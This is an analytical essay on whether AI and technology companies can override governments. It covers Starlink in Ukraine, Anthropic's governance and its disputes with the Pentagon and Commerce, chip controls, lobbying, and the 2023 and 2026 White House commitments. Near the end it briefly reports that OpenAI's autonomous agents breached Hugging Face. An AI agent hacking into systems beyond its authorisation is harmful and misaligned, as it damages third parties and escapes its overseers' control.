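If Reuters' sources are right, Musk cut off a working service in Kherson in the middle of a battle, on territory Ukraine was trying to recover. That would be stronger evidence of corporate power than his refusal over Crimea. But the account relies on anonymous sources and the alleged order has been denied, whereas Musk openly admits the Crimea refusal. Neither decision stopped Ukraine from retaking the city of Kherson that November. Reuters could not establish whether anyone in the White House or the Pentagon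 raised the matter with Musk afterwards, so it is not publicly known whether Washington tried to overrule him. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract to buy Starlink services for Ukraine, which gave it leverage as a paying customer. Ukraine's army still relies on the network.

### Who controls the companies

Musk could make those decisions because he controls SpaceX. Founders also hold a majority of the votes at some other AI developers, including Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Google's parent company, Alphabet (Larry Page and Sergey Brin). OpenAI's 2025 restructuring instead gave a nonprofit foundation the power to appoint the company's board.

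Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, spreads control among a few more people through an unusual arrangement. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, owned only about 2 percent of the company in August, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, so ordinary shares would have given him little say. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters but no right to any profit. The founders can therefore keep control after giving their wealth away, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake.

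The public can buy only ordinary shares, which together can never have more than 49.9 percent of the vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned these investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google, both large investors, hold shares with almost no votes. Amodei cannot act alone, because unless most of the co-founders agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares.

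The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trustees choose their own successors and that the trust's governing agreement is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. He also thinks the trustees look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

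Through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, people who gain nothing from Anthropic's profits have a real check on the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is also legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct. But neither those people nor any government chooses any of its directors.

### Countries with no frontier company

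Most governments have neither a frontier developer at home nor legal authority over one abroad. In April 2026, for example, Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Politico asked eight European national cybersecurity agencies about their contact with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks, and it had not been able to test the model.

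Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access to Anthropic's Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, The Next Web reported. Weeks of difficult negotiation followed. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, citing short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Around the start of June, Anthropic agreed to give access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but the agency began testing only three months later and without the latest version, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

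Anthropic may not have been free to grant the access to Mythos that the EU was waiting for. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, says that the White House opposed extending access to about 70 more organisations and that Anthropic told the Commission to ask Washington for permission. If that is right, Europe depended on the American government at least as much as on Anthropic, and the episode supports the view that states are the poles of world power.

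Newman takes the opposite view of middle powers, countries such as Canada that have influence but cannot dominate. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told them to get a seat "at the table" or end up "on the menu". Newman replies that he assumes states are still the main players, when companies reached the table first, though she accepts that states still have a role. Canada had already faced this kind of corporate power in 2023, when Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there rather than pay publishers under a new law.

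The middle powers hope to gain an advantage in one part of the industry, such as chips, energy or data centres, or to benefit from using AI more widely than others do. Segal doubts that this will be enough if frontier models keep needing enormous amounts of money and computing power. He thinks the countries that are behind may never catch up if AI systems also speed up AI research. Openly available models are a partial solution, but CEPS notes that they come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese developers and Europeans get them through American platforms.

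Many countries now talk of "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing under their own control. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, observe that Nvidia promotes the idea and regards its own chips as integral to it, so a country that pursues AI sovereignty with those chips takes on a new foreign supplier. They quote a French government commission that found public power "largely outmatched" in AI. They expect states and companies to cooperate and compete, with governments carrying out more of their functions through private systems, but they do not expect companies to replace states.

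Poorer countries have less to bargain with than the EU, which could grant or restrict access to a market of about 450 million people, or Britain, which could offer skilled testers. Segal warns that companies could cut a weaker state off from data, computing or models during a dispute over taxes or content. This is a prediction, but a government whose tax office runs on one company's cloud would have to take such a threat seriously.

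### How much of the technopolar claim this supports

The evidence easily supports the claim that technology companies influence relations between states. SpaceX's decisions affected a war, and access to Mythos became the subject of a transatlantic dispute.

The evidence supports the stronger claim, that companies can override states, mainly where the state has no authority over the company. Ukraine could not compel SpaceX, and the Europeans who wanted Mythos in spring 2026 had no legal power to demand it. No company in these cases defeated a clear order from its home government. When the US government issued one on 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all users, as DW reported.

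Nothing here suggests that companies have displaced states. Segal regards the leading AI developers as powerful geopolitical actors, but even he treats whether they or the state should govern AI as an open question, and he addresses his advice to policymakers in Washington.

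## Can governments still make the companies obey?

Ian Bremmer's critics think governments plainly can still make the companies obey. Stephen Walt, in the 2021 column that Boston Global Forum excerpts, advised betting on states over technology. He pointed out that the number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945, because peoples without one, such as the Kurds and the Palestinians, know how much that harms them. In an emergency, people turn to the government rather than to Apple's Tim Cook. States also decide when to fight, and in nearly every country citizens will risk their lives when told to.

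Walt's point about law matters more for AI. Companies have limited liability and legal personality because governments grant them, and American platforms escape liability for much of what their users post because of a law Congress passed in 1996. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* adds that governments can break up technology companies. In World Politics Review, Paul Poast doubts that Washington and Beijing should worry more about Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk than about each other.

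Alex Pentland of MIT, commenting on Walt's column, called the choice between states and technology a false one. He wrote that without its strength in technology, China would matter much less in the world and could not govern its own people so completely. That is true, but it supports Walt's argument at least as much as Bremmer's, since in his example the state has taken the technology for its own purposes.

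Bremmer had a better answer in his original essay. The companies that cut off Donald Trump and Parler in January 2021 acted on their own initiative, and an army is little use for deciding what a platform shows its users. Walt's argument is also about the very long run. He asked which would still exist in a hundred years, Facebook or France. France probably will, but we can't infer from that who will decide what AI models can do in 2030.

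Drezner, in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing* (2022), looked at what happened to the companies in the year after Bremmer's essay. Washington restricted chip sales to China, against the interests of global businesses such as Apple and Intel. Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and had to stay on good terms with the EU, whose commissioner Thierry Breton told him that Twitter's bird would "fly by our rules". Marxists have long said that the state depends on capital for investment and jobs. Drezner's explanation was that capital depends on the state just as deeply, and he quoted Bremmer's own remark that companies do well when they recast themselves as national champions.

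Drezner also thought the argument was not new. In the early 1970s Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that multinational companies and other private bodies had become important actors in world politics. They were right that such bodies mattered, but in Drezner's telling, decades of later scholarship showed that this had not transformed world politics. An earlier false alarm is only weak evidence that the current argument is wrong, and Drezner allowed that it might hold up better this century, though he doubted it.

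By 2025 Bremmer had conceded much of this, describing a Chinese state in full control and an American state entangled with its companies. The remaining dispute is over the override claim, that a company can defeat a government that has authority over it and is determined to get its way. Several governments have now tried to make companies obey them.

### China's technology companies after 2020

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Less than two weeks later they stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, his payments and lending company, two days before it was due to raise more than $30 billion. Alibaba paid an antitrust fine of about $2.8 billion the following spring, and Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. In the summer of 2021 regulators also had the ride-hailing app Didi removed from app stores, days after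 the company had listed in New York.

Beijing wanted control over credit, data and where Chinese companies raised their money. It could threaten the companies' licences and listings, and also their founders, who lived in a country without independent courts. The companies gave way every time. They had just as little say in how to respond to foreign demands. When the first Trump administration tried to force TikTok's sale to an American buyer, the Chinese government blocked the export of the app's algorithm. Drezner quotes a TikTok insider who believed that Beijing "would rather have the company die than have it sold".

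Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value in the crackdown, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and other founders to a televised meeting to encourage them. *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial* (Bradford, 2026) describes the dilemma behind this change of tone. The Communist Party regards powerful AI as a national priority, so it has to let the industry grow, but its censorship limits what the models can learn from. The Chinese state therefore needs its companies, but it chose when to punish them and when to stop, and no founder was in a position to refuse the invitation.

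### American chip controls

The United States has used a gentler method on Nvidia, the company that designs most of the chips used to train AI. In October 2022 it barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia responded with slower chips that fell just inside the limits. A year later the government tightened the limits to cover those chips, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, which cost the company $4.5 billion in unsold stock and broken commitments.

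In July 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the government changed its mind and agreed to license H20 sales. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. That December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25 percent share.

Nvidia adapted its products to each rule and worked to change the next one. Its success shows how much influence a large company can have in Washington, as Bremmer would expect. But it is weak evidence that companies can override governments, because Nvidia needed permission throughout and had to pay for it. Washington and Nvidia also could not settle the matter on their own, because Chinese officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

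### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

The hardest case for Walt and Drezner is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

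Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance which existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, labelling it a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and every other agency. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

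Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Agencies from the Treasury to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped using Claude within days. Anthropic told the courts that it stood to lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

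Anthropic sued twice because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the cases had different results. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair hearing. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and she found no real evidence of that risk. The day after the government signed the designation, it was still negotiating, and a senior Pentagon official wrote that "we are very close here". In April the government was discussing how to use Mythos. Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported.

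In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing things the military considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the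 full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither side has given way. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms and turned to other companies, including OpenAI, which announced a deal within hours of the break.

The Pentagon used its powers and did not get what it asked for, which looks like override, but Anthropic decided only what it would sell. It could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for the same purposes, and Hegseth had told Anthropic's executives that he had plenty of vendors who would never hold a veto over the department. A refusal would mean much more if only one company could supply the capability. Anthropic also relied on a federal judge to protect it from the wider penalties, which is the kind of dependence on the state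 that Walt described.

The best argument for the government is about democracy. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but holds that the company cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The institute filed the only outside brief for the Pentagon in the appeals case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that retired officers, former judges, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs for Anthropic.

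Officials who answer to voters have a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But if the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible, permission for every lawful use includes uses that no legislature has considered. Congress could set the limits itself, but so far it has focused on how the Pentagon may punish companies that refuse its terms. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill before Congress last summer would stop the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

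### What a supplier controls after delivery

The Pentagon justified the label partly by the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. The evidence in the California case suggested that it could not, and the government backed away from the claim. Once Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. Its usage policy is a contractual promise that it has no technical means of enforcing.

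The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, when the phase-out had barely started. American forces chose targets with the help of Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that reportedly ran on Claude. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. According to press reports, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

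A supplier can hardly be directing a war if it does not know whether its product was used in a strike. Elon Musk had far more control over Starlink in Ukraine because SpaceX ran the network itself. Anthropic influences a military customer almost entirely before delivery, when it trains the model and decides what the model will refuse to do. Katsas's fear about Claude's design is therefore more plausible than the fear of a hidden switch, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it.

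### The export order and the NSA's request

Four months after refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic obeyed a Commerce Department order within hours. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls, which had previously covered goods such as chips rather than access to an AI model.

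Anthropic disagreed with the order, but shut off both models for everyone that night, Americans included, to be sure of complying. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the government was concerned about a possible way round the safeguards that limited Fable's use for finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days.

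The two disputes ended differently because the Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement, and American law generally lets a company decline a contract, while Commerce only wanted the company to stop something and already had the legal power to make it stop. Governments are much better at stopping a company than at making it cooperate. The Defense Production Act might let them force cooperation, but Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it, so nobody knows whether a court would let him compel a company to supply a model without its restrictions.

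The most recent case is also the least clear. In early December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-making and code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Both companies had found that unreleased models were making rapid progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the Trump administration had made such a request, and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. One fear was that China might steal the work. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

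In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They did not announce a pause, and they justified testing their models' cryptographic abilities by saying that it gives defenders time to act.

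If the agency did ask for a pause, a company that ignored the request would not have violated any known order. The affair is therefore weak evidence about who would win a confrontation. It is better evidence about how the two sides handled information. The government learned of the weaknesses because the companies reported them, and it then had a say in what the public heard.

VandeHei goes further, claiming that the NSA examines unreleased models much more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to a secret regulatory regime. He names no source, but if he is right, the American state has much more power over frontier AI than its published rules suggest. Outside groups could not influence such a regime or even find out what it had decided.

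### Why governments hold back

States have therefore won most of these confrontations, at least where they had legal authority, but they don't start many. Two recent accounts of relations between states and technology companies try to explain how governments behave between confrontations.

The first is the theory of "techno-blocs", which starts from a position close to Bremmer's. A few companies control the inputs that advanced AI needs. Nvidia supplies about 92 percent of the graphics processors in data centres, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 65 percent of the world's contract-manufactured chips. Nvidia's programming software has become the industry standard, though no public body chose it. International trade rules offer no remedy, because governments designed them to constrain one another rather than companies. On this view, export controls, bans on foreign platforms and the push for "sovereign"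 AI are attempts by states to contain private power.

Few states can do that alone, so they form techno-blocs, selective alliances that include companies as partners. The United Arab Emirates, for example, got access to Nvidia's best chips by adopting American security standards and offering money and cheap energy. American cloud companies and G42, an Emirati firm, will jointly run a large computing campus in Abu Dhabi. China sells cloud services, surveillance systems and fibre-optic cable as a package, and by one count its companies have 97 cloud zones in 37 partner countries. These companies gain from belonging to a bloc, unlike earlier multinationals, which mostly wanted open markets.

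The theory explains the structure of these deals well but is less convincing about why governments make them. Washington restricted chip exports mainly to hold back China, a rival state, and the restrictions could work because Nvidia was dominant. A government that feared Nvidia's power above all would have had little reason to build a policy on it. The June order to Anthropic fits the theory better, since it restricted what an American company could do with its own model, but even there officials were worried about foreign users. Joining a techno-bloc also gives companies a say in decisions that they did not have before, which is hard to reconcile with an aim of containing them.

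Bradford emphasizes governments' willingness to act, since in her view they have the power to coerce technology companies and have often used it. A company can resist a law, but in the end it must comply or leave the market. Bradford concludes that OpenAI's sovereignty amounts to the freedom to stay out of a market. Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might not offer its products in the EU because of EU rules, but he withdrew the threat within days.

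Governments often choose not to use their power, she argues, because they depend on the companies for growth and security. American companies tell Congress that binding rules would help China win the technology race, and many legislators believe them. The EU, long the most eager to regulate, has begun to simplify its AI rules, hoping to become more competitive. The companies also depend on governments, because they need markets, legal protection and chips that cross several borders. No country has everything it needs. Even the United States, despite its computing power, depends on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, for the most advanced chips.

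Bremmer could fairly answer that a power governments are afraid to use is weaker than it looks. If legislators drop a bill because they think upsetting the country's AI companies would hurt it too much, the companies have got their way without an open confrontation, and a study of such confrontations will miss it. Susan Strange would have called this structural power, and it is probably the most important kind the companies have. But it lasts only while a government thinks the companies' success matters more than whatever it wants from them. When Washington's priorities suddenly changed in June 2026, Anthropic's importance to the American economy did not protect its two best models.

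### The verdict by country

In the United States, the evidence strongly supports the claim that companies have great influence, but mostly contradicts the claim that they can override the state. Nvidia changed national policy on its most sensitive exports, and fear of losing to China has kept Congress from passing binding rules. But Anthropic obeyed a legal prohibition on the day it arrived. It has managed to refuse to sell on the government's terms, though at great cost and with help from a court, and the appeals judges may yet narrow that freedom. If one company had a capability that no rival could match, that would test this conclusion more than anything that has happened so far.

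In China, even the claim that companies influence the government needs qualifying. Beijing has treated them more mildly since the crackdown because it wants what they build. The claim that companies can override the government is about as clearly wrong there as a claim of this kind can be.

The claim that companies can override governments is much stronger almost everywhere else, because most governments have little legal authority over the companies. The EU has some leverage through its market, and the Netherlands and Taiwan have some through chipmaking. But a company's apparent power abroad sometimes belongs to its home government, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June.

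Displacement finds no support in any of these countries, since even the companies that won concessions won them from governments.

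## What happens when governments and companies write the rules together?

A government can usually stop an AI company from doing something, but it often needs the company's help to know what to stop. This is the practical case for writing the rules together, and Bremmer and Suleyman make it most fully in their 2023 essay *The AI power paradox*. They argue that governments neither understand nor control AI, so any rules that leave out those who do are bound to fail. They therefore say companies should attend international AI summits and sign the resulting agreements, while states keep a final veto.

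### The argument for including companies

The claim about understanding has held up better than the claim about control. Britain's AI Security Institute finds faults that developers missed, but its researchers don't know how the companies trained the models. As for control, Anthropic withdrew two models the day an American export order arrived.

Bremmer and Suleyman also thought that AI moves too fast for legislators. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, came close to agreeing in September 2026, when he told reporters that technological change and "elusive" consensus had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). But inviting companies to take part does little to solve a lack of consensus, which is a different problem from a lack of knowledge.

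Even if governments know too little, it doesn't follow that companies should help write the rules. Drug companies know far more about their products than any regulator, and they run the clinical trials. The US Food and Drug Administration still decides what evidence they must produce, and it can keep a drug off the market until they do. A state that needs an AI company's knowledge can demand it by law, as the EU now does.

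Bremmer and Suleyman reply partly by pointing to earlier technologies. Governments gave companies so much leeway, they say, that the companies overstepped, and regulators then reacted harshly, which helped nobody. They argue that if developers took part from the start, there would be less need for costly and hostile regulation later. This is a good argument for making rules early but a weaker one for making them jointly, because the companies in their account had leeway because governments had not regulated, and a company that helps draft the rules might well ask for more of it.

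Their stronger reason is that AI crosses borders. No single government can regulate every developer, and a treaty that developers ignored would achieve little. But this applies mostly to countries without a frontier company of their own. The United States and China could bind most of the leading developers through domestic law if they agreed to.

In terms of the four degrees of influence, companies would share in the drafting and states would keep the decision. Companies would not have the same rights as states, which act on behalf of citizens, and some matters would stay with governments alone. The veto protects states less than it seems to, because they can use it to block a bad rule but not to obtain a good one that the companies refuse to sign. When an agreement is voluntary, each company can veto its own obligations.

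In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman want scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society organisations to have seats alongside governments and companies. Their example of a suitable forum is the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings technology companies together with research institutions and charities. The essay gives states a veto and lets companies sign, but it is vague about the role of the other groups and names no equivalent power for them.

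Suleyman had an interest in the essay's conclusion. He ran Inflection, which had signed voluntary commitments at the White House a few weeks before the essay came out, and he now heads Microsoft's AI business. The essay discloses his role at Inflection, and parts of it go against the industry's interests. It proposes making developers prove that their systems are safe and giving regulators direct access to the most important models. It also calls voluntary pledges, including Inflection's, welcome but "no substitute" for binding law.

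### Technoprudentialism

Bremmer and Suleyman call their proposal technoprudentialism, after macroprudential policy, the part of financial regulation that protects the stability of the whole system rather than the health of a single bank. For AI, this would mean finding and reducing risks to global stability without stifling innovation. They propose at least three international regimes, each based on an existing one.

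| Regime | Model | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Independent scientists regularly assess what AI can do, its risks and the policy options |
| Preventing an arms race | Arms control | The United States and China agree limits, and a third party monitors chips and data centres |
| Crisis response, through a "Geotechnology Stability Board" | The Financial Stability Board | Regulators watch for dangers, deal directly with the largest companies, and can have a dangerous open model taken down |

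The rules would also have to be "impermeable", covering the whole world and the whole supply chain, from chip factories to users. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, because one dangerous model could do untold damage, whereas many countries can make progress on climate change even if some do nothing. The plan therefore depends on cooperation between Washington and Beijing, which the two expect to be difficult.

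The comparison with finance supports a smaller role for companies than the one Bremmer and Suleyman want. They describe the Financial Stability Board as made up of central bankers, finance ministries and regulators. The authorities consult and supervise banks, which are not members, and national regulators turn the board's recommendations into binding rules. A body that copied this arrangement would consult AI companies but not admit them as members.

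Banking also shows what can go wrong when regulators rely on an industry's expertise. Under the 2004 Basel II agreement, regulators let the largest banks use their own internal models to calculate how much capital to hold against losses, since the banks understood their risks best. But the banks had an incentive to produce low figures, and after the 2008 financial crisis regulators limited how far the models could reduce the requirement. California now similarly lets AI companies set their own risk thresholds.

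The One World Trust, a British charity that works on global governance, supported all three regimes, but its *Beyond the Paradox* warns that bringing technology companies into rule-making could give them undue influence, as they already have a record of shaping regulation to suit themselves. It asks for a detailed plan to protect the proposed bodies and their staff from improper pressure by companies or governments. It adds that international bodies have sometimes favoured the larger economies, so a fair system would have to build up expertise in every country as well as allocate votes.

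These are reasonable demands, and Bremmer and Suleyman had mostly not addressed them. They tell governments to guard against regulatory capture but do not explain how. The reply is less useful on remedies. One World Trust suggests an overarching convention like the one on the law of the sea, which is at least a familiar kind of treaty. It also wants to explore a world federal government, though it admits this is a distant prospect.

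### Evidence of capture

Some evidence supports the worry about undue influence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about whether and how the industry shapes rules in its own favour. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information that reaches policymakers. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned the industry's high status, which can make officials defer to it.

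The experts worried most about capture that led to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. The seventeen interviews show how informed people think influence works, but not whether any particular law would have been different without it. The channel the experts named most often operates before a law is drafted, so a rule against improper lobbying on the text would miss it. And if companies manage what officials know, then companies are partly responsible for the ignorance that Bremmer and Suleyman give as a reason for including them.

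The EU's AI Act is a more concrete example. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had argued in a 2022 paper to European officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. The final law did not classify such models as high-risk by default. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for the most general models with codes of conduct. The French company Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, with help from its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The law nevertheless kept binding duties for general-purpose models. The companies clearly had access and won some of what they wanted, but they did not control the result.

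Spending on lobbying has risen quickly. According to company disclosures to Congress, OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million in the same years. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, although it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. In Brussels, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's annual lobbying spending at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million two years earlier.

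The sums spent on elections are larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that prefers light national rules to state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

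AI companies are spending against each other, and people accuse them of capturing regulation in opposite ways, either by using their influence to keep rules weak or by asking for strict rules that only they can afford to follow. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of the second in October 2025, saying it was spreading fear to capture regulation. An official who hears from both camps has more information than one who hears from a united industry. But both camps consist of large AI companies and their investors, and questions on which those companies agree may never come up.

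Smaller AI labs have also complained that the government kept a new voluntary framework for frontier models private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies agreed the framework with officials at a White House meeting in early August 2026. Such secrecy helps the companies that were at the meeting, even if nobody intended it to. It also prevents public comment, since academics and campaign groups can't criticise a text they haven't seen.

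### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration had already tried writing rules with the companies. In July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The eight commitments included testing models before release, partly with independent experts, and sharing information about risks with governments and each other. Companies also promised to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, to help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

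In *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on severe AI risks, called the promises timely and technically well informed, even though they were non-binding and applied only to future models more powerful than those already available. The Batch's *ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI* was more sceptical, arguing that most of the promises were so vague that the companies could declare success while doing little beyond what they were already doing.

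Later research partly supports both views. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed scoring guide to grade the 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

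The method counts only what companies disclose, so a company that protected its weights well but kept quiet about it would score zero. Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security, so the 17 percent figure probably understates what they did. The method is much fairer for promises to inform the public, because an undisclosed report does not inform anyone. All 16 companies had made the same promises, but some did far more than others to keep them, and those that did little faced no penalty.

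Part of the 2023 deal became binding for a while. The White House was preparing an executive order alongside the deal, and President Biden signed it that October. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A voluntary agreement can lead to a legal duty, but a duty created by executive order may not survive a change of president.

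### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published a new agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence; "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). All the signatories except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the new agreement.

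The agreement followed a series of security incidents. In the most prominent, OpenAI's autonomous agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists the executives who met Trump as Elon Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Brockman, who was now helping to settle the rules, had helped fund a campaign a year earlier over who should be elected to write them. No union, university or campaign group signed the document.

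The four points cover internal controls, the staff responsible for them, outside assessment and oversight by the board. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended). It also promises to give its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into systems. That is a sensible response to the Hugging Face breach, but it depends on managers listening to those staff. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the breach.

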